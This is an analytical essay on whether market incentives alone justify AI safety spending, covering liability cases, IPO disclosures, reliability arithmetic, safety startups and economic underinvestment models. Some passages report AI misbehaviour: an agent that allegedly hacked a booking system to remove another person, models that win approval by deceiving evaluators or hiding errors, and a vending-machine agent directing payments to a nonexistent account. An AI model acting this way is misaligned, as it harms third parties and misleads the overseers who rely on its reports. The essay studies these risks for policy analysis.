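# Whether commercial incentives alone justify investment in AI safety and reliability

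## What counts as a commercial reason for safety

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) or put it into their products lose money when it goes wrong, because customers leave, demand refunds or take legal action. Some spending on testing, security and accuracy therefore pays for itself, and even a company with no concern for the public would do it. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and companies should steer the technology, disagree about how much safety this incentive can lead to. The answer determines how much is left for the law to do.

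In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) imagines several competing travel agencies that use an AI chatbot to answer customer questions. When a customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives legal advice that it is not qualified to give. Suppose it wrongly promises a full refund, and the customer cancels but gets no refund. The customer has lost the price of the trip and some hours on the phone. The agency loses the customer, some reputation and perhaps the refund after all. The company that trained the underlying language model has lost nothing so far, and has probably earned a fee for the conversation. If the customer also forwarded the advice to a friend who had booked elsewhere, and the friend cancelled too, then someone unknown to both companies has also lost out.

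In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that travellers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and asked for the difference back. An airline employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the fault for correction, but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

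Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating part of a website as a separate legal person. No chatbot supplier was a party to the case, and Air Canada disclosed nothing about the nature of the chatbot, so it remains unclear whether an outside company built it.

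### Reliability, safety and their neighbours

One could accurately call that chatbot unreliable, unsafe or badly tested. These words mean different things, and much of the argument about commercial incentives depends on which one a speaker means.

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its user asked, without errors or breakdowns. Safety is the prevention of harm to anyone, whether from accident, misuse or people losing control of the system. Wrong advice about a refund is a failure of both. But if a fraudster pays for a model to write fake messages from a bank, and the messages are fluent, convincing and always on time, the model is reliable but unsafe, because the better it works, the more people lose their savings.

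Security protects models, data and connected systems against attackers. Security and safety require the same work when a thief could use the chatbot to pull passport numbers out of the agency's booking system. But safety also covers harm that involves no attacker, as when the chatbot on Air Canada's website misled Moffatt.

Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of a whole society. A chatbot trained on customer ratings might gradually start promising refunds because customers like to hear about them, which would be a failure of both alignment and safety. A chatbot that faithfully repeats an out-of-date refund policy is aligned in the narrow sense, but a customer who relies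 on it could still lose a holiday.

Evaluation means systematically testing, before or after release, what a model can do, how it fails and what effects it has. A few dozen trial questions about bereavement fares would probably have caught Air Canada's mistake. In such a case, testing is nearly the same as safety work, provided that someone acts on the result. But tests can also miss harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. A travel agency that chose a model for its benchmark score and pleasant manner might well pick one of the less reliable ones.

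### From the developer to the stranger

An AI system can involve four kinds of parties. A developer trains a general AI model and sells access to it. A deployer builds that model into its own product or operations, as the travel agency does. An end user deals with the deployer's product. A third party is anyone harmed by the system who neither sold nor bought it. The clearest examples are people like the friend, who have no dealings with the other three. Bengio and colleagues use "AI developer" for both developers and deployers, but separating the two helps with questions of money because they lose different things.

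In Tsoy's analysis, the deployer earns money from sales and pays for production, accidents, access to the model and its own safety work. The developer earns the access fees and pays for running the model and for its own safety work. Tsoy assumes that accidents don't harm the developer's reputation or make it liable, because it doesn't fully control how deployers further train and use the model. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the deployer money and the developer can bargain for part of the saving through a higher fee.

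The assumption is a simplification, but it has some support. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons, commenting on the Air Canada ruling, expect courts to hold the business that deploys a consumer chatbot responsible when something goes wrong. One small-claims decision is weak evidence for that forecast, and the harm can still affect the developer in several other ways.

A developer loses money most directly when a customer harmed by a bad answer buys its next model elsewhere. A customer who stays can ask for a refund, or for a clause in the next contract that makes the developer liable for part of any damage. The developer may also be sued or fined directly. Investors who expect this will pay less for its shares and lenders will charge it more interest, making it more expensive to raise money. Staff who come to distrust the company's conduct may also leave, taking knowledge that is expensive to replace.

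Most of these routes appear in the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports the company's warning that people could sue it over harm from its models, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (NDTV Profit) reports a more general warning that failing to manage safety risks could hurt the brand, the business and its finances. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Mint) lists damage to reputation and stricter regulation. It also lists difficulty keeping key staff, but counts that among the mundane risks and does not tie it to accidents.

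Mint also reports that a serious incident at another company could damage the reputation of the entire AI industry, including Anthropic. An accident can therefore harm a developer whose own precautions could not have prevented it. The company that caused the accident has less reason to be careful, because its rivals bear part of the harm.

Securities law requires companies to tell buyers of shares what might go wrong, and Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that these lists of risks are often sprawling. The prospectus is decent evidence that safety can affect a company's finances in these ways, but it doesn't show how much money is involved.

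### The costs that stay outside

Some harm never becomes a cost to the company that caused it. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter the price. The friend who cancelled because of forwarded advice bears such a cost. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as service provider and consumer. The friend has no such relationship with the agency and would probably have a much weaker claim. In a graver example from Bengio and colleagues, someone uses a person's likeness to generate intimate images without consent. The victim bears the psychological and social cost, which the product's price does not reflect.

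In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that the prospectus, about 30% of which deals with risks, treats harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. The article contrasts this with cases from a register of 103 AI risks, developed with Oxfam, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. It is an opinion piece by the register's creator, and a prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omissions are not evidence of indifference. The contrast still illustrates well which harms a purely commercial calculation leaves out. Chakravorti adds that shareholders may eventually pay for some of these harms. The externality shrinks to the extent that they do, and expect to.

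A second difficulty is information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more than the buyer about how safe the product is. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model did in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this stays undisclosed. A buyer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one has little reason to pay the careful one extra.

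Making a model safer can also require a developer to give up performance, money or time, a loss known as the alignment tax. A chatbot that refused every question about cancellations would never give wrong advice about them, but the agency would soon switch it off. Tsoy avoids most of this problem by assuming that companies have already chosen their preferred balance between usefulness and safety, so more safety training only brings the model closer to it.

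The best amount to spend on safety depends on whose losses are counted. The private optimum is the amount that is best for the company, beyond which another dollar of safety work would save it less than a dollar. The social optimum is the amount that is best when everyone's losses are included. Economic studies sometimes use a measure between the two. Tsoy's main analysis compares what companies spend with what would maximise "market welfare", meaning company profits plus the benefit consumers get from their purchases. That sum does not directly include the harm accidents do to consumers, and the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, so companies could spend enough by this measure and still fall short of the social optimum.

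### Some, enough, and the right kinds

The claim that commercial incentives justify investment in safety can mean three things. The weakest is that they justify some investment, which almost nobody disputes. An Air Canada employee flagged the chatbot for correction a year before the ruling, and even Bengio and colleagues, under the heading of market failure, claim only that companies may have too little incentive to reduce harm.

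A much stronger claim is that the incentives justify enough spending. This is true only if the amount that is best for the company is close to the amount that is best for society. Moffatt's case gives some reason to doubt that it is. Recovering C$650.88 in damages took about fifteen months. Many people would have accepted the coupon or given up, and whenever a customer does so, the company pays for less than the full harm.

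The claim that commercial incentives justify the right kinds of safety work is separate from the claims that they justify some safety work or enough of it. A company could spend heavily on safety but put nearly all of the money into accuracy and uptime, because paying customers notice those, and leave little for work that protects other people from misuse of the same model. A large testing budget shows that some safety work pays, but not that the budget is large enough or spent on the right things.

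### What "alone" means

Whether these incentives suffice *alone* depends on what the word excludes. It can't sensibly exclude all law. Moffatt recovered the money through negligent misrepresentation, the old civil wrong of carelessly telling people something untrue that they rely on to their loss. Rivers took the test for it from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision, and the claim needed no AI statute. Without law of this sort there would be no enforceable contracts, and the question would not apply to any real economy.

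Expected regulation is harder to classify. A developer may tighten its safeguards today because it fears a strict statute in three years, and its finance director would treat that risk like any other cost. But counting this as a commercial reason would credit the market with the effects of threatened legislation. The argument that commercial incentives make new laws unnecessary would then depend partly on developers expecting new laws.

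The sensible definition falls between the two. It includes existing law in the commercial case, even when a court applies an old rule to a new product, but excludes laws that a legislature might pass and the fear of them. A commercial incentive is then any reason to spend that rests on expected revenue, avoided cost or company value under existing law and in existing markets. This definition makes the commercial case look somewhat weaker than it does from inside a company, but that seems acceptable because the question can then have either answer.

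There are four competing views on whether commercial incentives alone justify investment in AI safety. One is that unsafe AI does not sell, so developers who want customers will make their models safe without being forced to. Another is that developers spend too little on safety because much of the harm falls on people who are not party to the sale. A third is that competition lowers safety, since a developer that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to one that releases sooner. The last is that liability, insurance and regulation can make up for weak market incentives by making companies pay for the harm they cause or requiring them to prevent it.

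## The view that unsafe AI does not sell

At Stanford's business school in 2026, a student asked Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, how a company devoted to safety handles the need to make money. Amodei replied that the two aims conflict less than people expect. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which do not ask for a Claude that makes more things up. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said, according to a transcript published by McDowell (2026). Her brother Dario, the chief executive, had made much the same case to *Fortune*. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) quotes him on the "synergies" between safety research and what companies want to buy: "Businesses value trust and reliability." These remarks show how Anthropic argues, but they are poor evidence of what buyers do, because both Amodeis sell the product they are describing.

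Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, took a similar view when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *If your AI model is going to sell* (2023), Belfield argued that many of GPT-4's most remarkable gains over earlier models were in safety, and that OpenAI's months of safety work gave it a competitive advantage. One release is not enough to settle the matter, and customers may have chosen GPT-4 because it was also much better at reasoning and coding than its predecessor.

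The most general form of the view is part of a debate about "alignment by default", the hope that AI systems will turn out aligned without unusual effort. Some people think ordinary training methods will be enough. Others think those methods will fall short, but that companies competing to sell useful and harmless products will find and pay for whatever is missing. A more cautious group expects that ordinary law, such as liability and safety standards, will have to help. Only the second position credits markets. If models turn out to be safe because safety is technically easy, that would be little evidence about commercial incentives, because they would hardly have been needed.

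### The steps of the argument

The argument matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own instead of only answering questions. It has five steps:

1. Buyers bear the cost when an AI system fails. This is an empirical claim, and it holds only for the harm that lands on the buyer.
2. The cost rises as the system acts with less supervision. This is also empirical.
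3. Buyers will not give valuable work to an agent they cannot trust. This is an empirical claim about behaviour, and it assumes that buyers can tell which agents deserve trust.
4. How safe its agents are therefore limits what a developer can earn. This follows from the earlier steps, provided that the agents are otherwise able to do the work and that nothing else, such as price, holds back sales first.
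5. Developers will pay for the safety work that raises the limit. This is partly empirical, because money has to be able to buy the improvement and there must be no cheaper way to win the sale.

Air Canada's payment to Moffatt is a small example of a deployer paying for a failure. Kahn describes a trial that shows the effect of autonomy. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the vending machines at Anthropic's headquarters. The model told staff to send payments to an account that did not exist. It offered a 25% discount to all Anthropic employees, who made up almost everyone in the office, and it stocked tungsten cubes, which are expensive and useless. If a chatbot had only suggested these things to a human shopkeeper, the shopkeeper would have lost a minute reading them. Because the model ran the shop, its bad ideas became business decisions.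 The stakes were low for Anthropic, but few companies would let the same model run their payroll.

It is harder to establish whether buyers hold back for lack of trust. A Salesforce manager told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But Kahn also attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance, above all in coding, and adds that most businesses will currently pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. This preference for reliability supports the argument only to the extent that reliability and safety require the same work.

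Executives at Anthropic tend to treat safety and reliability as the same thing. Kate Jensen, who heads its business in the Americas, said customers want to know, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A fraudster who asks a model to write fake bank messages wants to know that too, so a model can meet this standard and still be unsafe.

Dario Amodei himself limits the argument to certain markets. He told Kahn that selling to businesses aligns a developer's incentives on safety with those of its customers, whereas consumer companies tend to make money from attention and so have a reason to make their products addictive, as with chatbots designed as "AI girlfriends". His rivals are stronger in the consumer market, which is a reason for some caution, but the reasoning seems sound. People can enjoy and pay for a product that is bad for them, and the harm may even help to sell it. In such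 a market, the claim that unsafe AI does not sell would be false.

### Why longer tasks make reliability worth more

The best support for the argument is a calculation of how small error rates affect long tasks. Suppose an agent has to complete a task of *n* steps, one wrong step ruins the whole task, and the agent gets each step right with probability *p*. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the agent completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. For a task of 100 steps, that is about 37% if *p* is 0.99 and about 90% if *p* is 0.999.

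| Steps in the task | 0.99 per step | 0.999 per step | 0.9999 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A customer who asks single questions would hardly notice the difference between the first two agents. The second succeeds 9 percentage points more often on ten-step tasks and 54 points more often on 100-step tasks. On 1,000-step tasks, the first almost always fails, while the second succeeds more than a third of the time.

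The gain peaks at about 70 percentage points for tasks of roughly 255 steps and then shrinks, because even the better agent usually fails at very long tasks. But longer tasks are generally worth more. If a task's value is proportional to its length and failures cost nothing, the first agent earns the most per attempt on tasks of about 100 steps and the second on tasks of about 1,000. At those lengths, the second earns about ten times as much per attempt as the first.

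In practice, failures do cost something. If a finished task is worth *V* to the buyer and a failed one costs *L*, using the agent pays on average when *pⁿ* is greater than *L*/(*V* + *L*). If success is worth $100 and failure costs $900, the agent has to succeed more than 90% of the time. A buyer could then trust the first agent with tasks of up to 10 steps and the second with tasks of up to 105. When holders of the view claim that safety limits revenue, they mean that a developer that cuts errors tenfold can sell its agent for jobs about ten times as long.

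The argument weakens when failures harm people other than the buyer, because *L* includes only the buyer's own losses. If $500 of the $900 fell on others, the buyer would need a success rate of only 80% and would trust the first agent with tasks of up to 22 steps, which fail about twice as often as 10-step tasks.

Buyers may also offset the improvement by delegating more work. In the example, the better agent fails about one in ten tasks of 105 steps, the same rate as the worse agent on tasks of 10 steps. Failures fall roughly tenfold for a given amount of work, but if companies delegate ten times as much, the total number of failures stays about the same, and a failure in the middle of a long task may do more damage.

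These numbers assume that errors are independent, which is surely not quite true, because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult tasks. If an agent never errs in half of its 100-step tasks and gets each step right with probability 0.98 in the other half, its average per step is still 0.99, but it finishes about 57% of the tasks instead of 37%. Agents can also notice and correct mistakes, which raises the figure further. On the other hand, an early mistake can cause later ones, and an agent that fails in the same way for every customer could do far more harm in a single week than independent errors would suggest. A long task still gives an agent more chances to fail, but the percentages are not forecasts.

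### Safety as a product

A buyer can get from 0.99 to 0.999 reliability without a better model by adding a second system that watches the agent and catches nine out of ten errors in time to undo them. Companies can sell such systems, which has led several founders to a variant of the argument. They say developers need not do all the safety work themselves because specialist companies will supply testing, monitoring and assurance (independent evidence that a system is safe) at a profit.

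Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour before developers release them. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argues that as such systems take over more of the economy, the people overseeing them will need tools to keep them safe and secure. He compares this with computer security, whose market is about 5 to 10% of the size of the IT market. At that ratio, businesses would spend about another $5 to $10 on safety for every $100 they spent on AI. This is only an analogy, and it suits the interests of someone founding a company, but it makes a large market at least plausible.

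Apollo Research has acted on this idea. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated mission against its shareholders' interests (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited fast-growing demand for its research and testing, and set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools for monitoring agents. One product, Watcher, treats a coding agent as an untrusted device on a company's network. According to the Foresight Institute profile *Marius Hobbhahn*, Watcher enforces the company's rules on every agent and shows the security team what each one is doing. An employer whose agents can delete files or leak passwords has an obvious reason to buy it.

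*AI safety needs startups*, a March 2026 post by BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety, argues more broadly for safety start-ups. Most AI runs outside the companies that develop it, so a start-up inside the supply chain can see where things go wrong and put its fix straight into a product. Venture capital also far exceeds philanthropic funding. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a post from April 2026, begins by observing that most organisations in the field are non-profits. People who favour companies see this as a weakness, because a non-profit can spend years on work that only its funders value, whereas a company finds out fairly soon whether anyone wants what it makes.

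Customers pay to protect their own files, money and reputation, and may pay nothing for research that would protect everybody else. A founder who set out to reduce extreme risks can drift towards ordinary software through a series of reasonable decisions to follow that demand. Apollo evidently takes this danger seriously, because its announcement included new governance rules meant to keep the company to its mission. A company that tests models for their developers also has a reason to stay on good terms with them, at least if they pay for the tests.

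The business also involves a technical gamble, because tools that sell today have to remain useful for far more capable systems. Hobbhahn gives some reasons to expect this: agents will probably keep working with other software in readable forms such as code, and much of computer security does not depend on a model's internals. But *The case for AGI safety products* calls this a "very load-bearing assumption" and says that readers who reject it should not be convinced. Investors need not care much whether it holds, since a monitor that works for five years can be a good investment even if it later fails.

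Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* urges investors to back safety start-ups. It describes these investors as seeking returns and making AI easier to adopt only as a side effect. But it also accepts that some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions".

### Products that only seem to work

The first objection to this argument is that customers pay for what they can see. A model that appears to do what its users want may not be doing it, or may stop doing it once it becomes more capable or is used in an unfamiliar situation. Part of the problem is that training on human feedback rewards a model for winning approval, which more capable models can do by deceiving the people who judge them, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* warns.

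Suppose a developer's agent makes a visible error in one step out of a hundred. The developer can prevent nine out of ten of these errors, or it can train the agent on customers' ratings until nine out of ten escape notice. Either way, the customer sees one error in a thousand steps and is willing to pay for longer tasks. A developer that measures success by complaints can bring about the second outcome without intending to. The argument that unsafe AI does not sell assumes that there is no cheaper way to win the sale than real safety, but making errors harder to notice may be cheaper.

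A related objection is that the safety work most in need of outside help is the work customers won't pay for, because developers will do the rest anyway. Research into whether a model is deceiving its overseers is a likely example, since a customer who sees no deception has little reason to pay for a search. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) accept that alignment work has both commercial and safety value, but suggest that governments and other institutions acting in the public interest should specifically support the part that reduces accidents or misuse. This advice makes sense only if the part that protects the public can be separated from the commercially valuable part.

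Defenders of the commercial view have two answers. The more modest one is that hidden errors are eventually discovered. An auditor finds a false entry in a company's accounts, the company stops using the model, and the developer learns that seeming reliable is not enough to keep customers. This is convincing for frequent, moderate errors that somebody can eventually trace to the model. It is less convincing for a rare failure that is very large the first time it happens, because developers and customers learn from losses only after they occur, and that first loss may be the one they most needed to prevent.

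The bolder answer, from the 2023 debate, is that a developer has to satisfy other people as well as its customers. Society may become alarmed about powerful AI as abruptly as it did about COVID-19, which it ignored in February 2020 before accepting lockdowns a few weeks later. If a model were then widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, "probably safe" would not satisfy governments, journalists, or the developer's own staff and board. Current training methods depend on people checking what a model does, and nobody can properly check 100,000 lines of code too complicated to follow. A developer that found a convincing way to align such a model could deploy it while its rivals waited. Even if there were only a 50% chance of this barrier to deployment appearing, the solution would be worth a great deal.

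This is a good reason for a developer to invest early, but much of the pressure comes from outside the market. Governments block releases through laws or emergency powers, and fear of future laws is not a commercial incentive as defined above. The remaining pressure comes from the staff, the board and the press, who might stop a model that looks dangerous but are mostly no better than customers at recognising a dangerous model that looks safe.

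Dario Amodei has argued that the way Anthropic competes can start a "race to the top" on safety, TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports. Such a race requires rivals to copy good practice. But if alignment methods became as valuable as the bolder answer suggests, a developer would have a strong motive to keep its methods secret, which could make them harder to copy.

The most telling qualification comes from Daniela Amodei, who said at Stanford that safety and revenue had been "100% in alignment", but only "until pretty recently". She said models were now improving so fast that Anthropic needed longer to understand the risks than its customers wanted to wait. Her example was the Mythos class of models, which Anthropic had held back from general release because attackers could use them against computer systems. She expected that all of Anthropic's customers would love to use these models, and called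 refusing customers uncomfortable. Her account flatters her own company's restraint, but it describes buyers eager for a model that its developer did not yet consider safe to release, and the reason she gave for making them wait was Anthropic's mission.

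## The view that markets spend too little on safety

Anthropic kept customers waiting for one class of models, but economic theory gives reasons to doubt that developers spend enough on safety year after year. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace, and that much of the harm from AI could fall on third parties.

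The evidence is limited. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well these work in the long run. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so its concern rested on economic principles and research into other industries.

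Cybersecurity is probably the closest of those industries to AI, and even there researchers have disagreed about whether companies spend too little. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* starts from the premise that companies have a "strong tendency" to do so. But after the White House cited market failure in 2003 to justify government action on cybersecurity, Garcia and Horowitz objected that the claim lacked empirical or theoretical support. The claim that AI developers spend too little on safety therefore rests mostly on theory.

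### How much a company would choose to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should pay to protect its data. Their reasoning applies to any accident that money can make less likely. Let *v* be the probability of the accident if the company spends nothing extra, *L* the loss if it happens, *z* the spending and *α* a measure of how well spending works. In a simple version of the model, the company chooses *z* to minimise

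*z* + *vL*/(*αz* + 1)

The first term is the cost of the precautions, and the second is the loss the company should still expect after taking them. Suppose amounts are in millions of dollars, and *v* and *α* are both 0.1. The first $10 million then halves the risk, from 10% to 5%. Halving it again takes another $20 million, and the next halving takes a further $40 million.

At the private optimum, the next dollar of spending saves one dollar. This happens when *vαL*/(*αz* + 1)² = 1, which gives *z* = (√(*vαL*) − 1)/*α*.

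Now suppose the accident would cost $10 billion in total, of which the company would bear $1 billion. A $1 billion loss is realistic for a single company. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, a data breach cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements.

| Millions of dollars, except the risk | Best for the company | Best for society |
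|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | 21.6 | 90 |
| Remaining risk of the accident | 3.2% | 1% |
| Company's expected loss | 31.6 | 10 |
| Everyone's expected loss | 316 | 100 |
| Everyone's expected loss plus the spending | 338 | 190 |

Raising the spending from $21.6 million to $90 million would cost the company $68.4 million and save it only $21.6 million, though it would save everyone together $216 million. A well-run company that looks only at its own accounts will therefore refuse the increase, even though it has calculated its own risk correctly.

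In the example, commercial incentives alone lead the company to achieve about three quarters of the reduction in risk that society would want, which cuts outsiders' expected losses from $900 million to $285 million at no cost to them. But this depends on the company having a large stake in the accident. If it would bear $100 million or less of the $10 billion, its best choice under the formula is to spend nothing, because even the first dollar of precautions would save it no more than a dollar. A developer could be in that position when its model helps a fraudster steal from strangers.

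Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou later extended the model to externalities, counting outsiders' losses along with the company's, as the right-hand column does. Their article appears in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). In the original model, for two broad families of formulas, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without extra precautions. For the simple formula above, the limit is 25%. In the extended model, the 37% limit applies to the combined expected losses of the company and outsiders. Under this theory, companies should therefore spend more than they would choose to, but far less than the harm at stake, which leaves some risk in place.

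Courts can narrow the gap by making companies pay for outsiders' losses. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate the size of those losses and how much of them the legal system makes the company pay.

The values of *v* and *α* here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Gordon and Loeb also assume that every extra dollar buys a little more protection, but a research project can spend millions before it protects anyone. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. As long as extra precautions keep reducing the risk, a company that bears only part of the loss will stop investing in them too early.

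### Harm to people outside the sale

A company bears only part of the loss its AI causes when some of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. The user could reasonably have regarded this as good service. The person who lost the place was not a customer of the agent's developer, so they could not punish it by buying elsewhere.

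Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that market forces give companies some reason to make products safe. But they expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not customers, such as pedestrians and other drivers injured when a car's safety systems fail. The same problem arises further up the supply chain. In Tsoy's model, the developer values safety because deployers will pay for it, so the developer has no reason to prevent harm that costs the deployers nothing.

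A fair account should also include benefits to outsiders. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence law for AI partly because it is more sensitive than the alternatives to the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. A medical model, for example, might help researchers find a drug that saves patients who never paid the developer. These benefits are no reason to skip a safeguard that costs only money. But if a safeguard makes the model refuse useful questions, outsiders lose some of the benefits too, and the best level of caution may be lower than it would be if only the harms counted.

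### Losses larger than the company

Even if a company were liable for all the harm it caused, it could pay only what it owned. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for someone who cannot pay for the harm they may cause. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) applies the idea to AI developers, whose liability is limited in practice by their ability to pay. Beyond that limit, they have no financial reason to add precautions, and the victims bear the remaining loss.

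How soon a developer reaches that point depends on its size. Lawfare compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and with the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A few developers might survive paying for damage on Katrina's scale, but none could pay for damage on the pandemic's scale. Insurance could help a company pay for more damage, but insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the costs could be extremely high, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

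Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who describes himself as a sceptic of regulation. Suppose Anthropic releases a model and someone uses it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. If Anthropic is worth $800 billion, it can bear at most 16% of the loss. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophes when doing so has real costs today. The argument requires only a malicious customer, not machines turning against people, which Ball told 80,000 Hours he considers fairly unlikely.

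A company that stands to lose everything has a large incentive to prevent the attack, though a smaller one than society needs it to have, so "little incentive" is too strong, as Baker points out. Baker assumes that a $400 billion bill would be enough to bankrupt the company, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. In Baker's model, where each further dollar buys less safety, the company would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. Counting both the spending and the remaining expected harm, the total cost to society would be about $122 million if the company spent the lower amount and $44 million if it spent the higher one.

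Someone who trusts the market could reply that this arithmetic gives too little weight to the fear of bankruptcy. Founders would lose their fortunes, and executives their jobs and reputations. It is hard to think of a stronger commercial motive, and this fear probably does make developers more careful.

But the motive is equally strong for every accident large enough to ruin the company. The table below applies the Gordon-Loeb formula to an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, again with *α* at 0.1. The company is worth $800 billion, and the generous assumption is that it pays for all of the harm until it has nothing left.

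| Harm if the accident happens | Company spends | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4.1 million | $4.1 million |
| $800 billion | $18.3 million | $18.3 million |
| $5 trillion | $18.3 million | $60.7 million |
| $16 trillion | $18.3 million | $116.5 million |

Up to $800 billion, the company does what society would want. Above that, its spending stays the same however much worse the accident gets.

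Gordon and Loeb warn that they did not design their model for catastrophic losses. It treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size, and most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. If the company's managers feared ruin enough to count it as a loss of three times the company's value, they would spend $39 million. That is more than twice what would be best for society if an accident would cost $800 billion, but still too little if it would cost $5 trillion. The managers' fear increases spending, but the amount they spend still does not depend on how much harm an accident would cause to society.

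A company may also be less afraid of an accident that would bankrupt it if it expects to be rescued or is already close to failure. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that governments tend to rescue organisations whose failure would endanger the economy or national security, for example with bailout money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that start-ups that fail to grow as promised can stall and lose their investors' support. If managers think their company will probably fail without a quick release, they have less to lose from such an accident.

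AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that people may build an AI system they know could cause human extinction, even though they would die too. One person's expected loss from the risk can be small compared with what that person expects to gain, and somebody else might build the system anyway. The law doesn't help, because nobody would be left to sue, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out.

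Economists who favour free markets can accept this reasoning. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a teacher of microeconomics, argues that even a staunch advocate of markets should worry about where they are leading if smarter-than-human AI would pose a significant existential risk. The conclusion depends on that condition, so someone who thinks such disasters are practically impossible can accept the whole argument about bankrupt companies and still see little need for more spending.

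### Research that rivals can copy

Some safety work is worth its cost to the industry as a whole but not to any one developer. Suppose a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in expected losses. The method is worth $100 million to the industry, but any developer that funded it alone would lose $30 million. The five could split the cost, though each would be better off if the other four paid.

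Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published safety research fits this description well. A developer could keep a method secret, but then it would protect only that developer's users, and rivals would have to pay to rediscover it or go without.

This problem differs from harm to third parties because it would remain even if every company paid in full for its own accidents. It should affect some kinds of safety work more than others. A developer that hires staff to watch for misuse of its own model keeps most of the commercial benefit, while one that discovers a general way to make models honest may soon see its competitors using it.

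Companies do sometimes produce research that others can copy. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of training on human feedback in 2017, and rival developers later adopted the method. But the method also made models much more useful, so its inventors could expect to profit from it even after others copied it. The shortage should be worst for research that makes models safer without making them easier to sell.

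### Harm that comes late or leaves no trail

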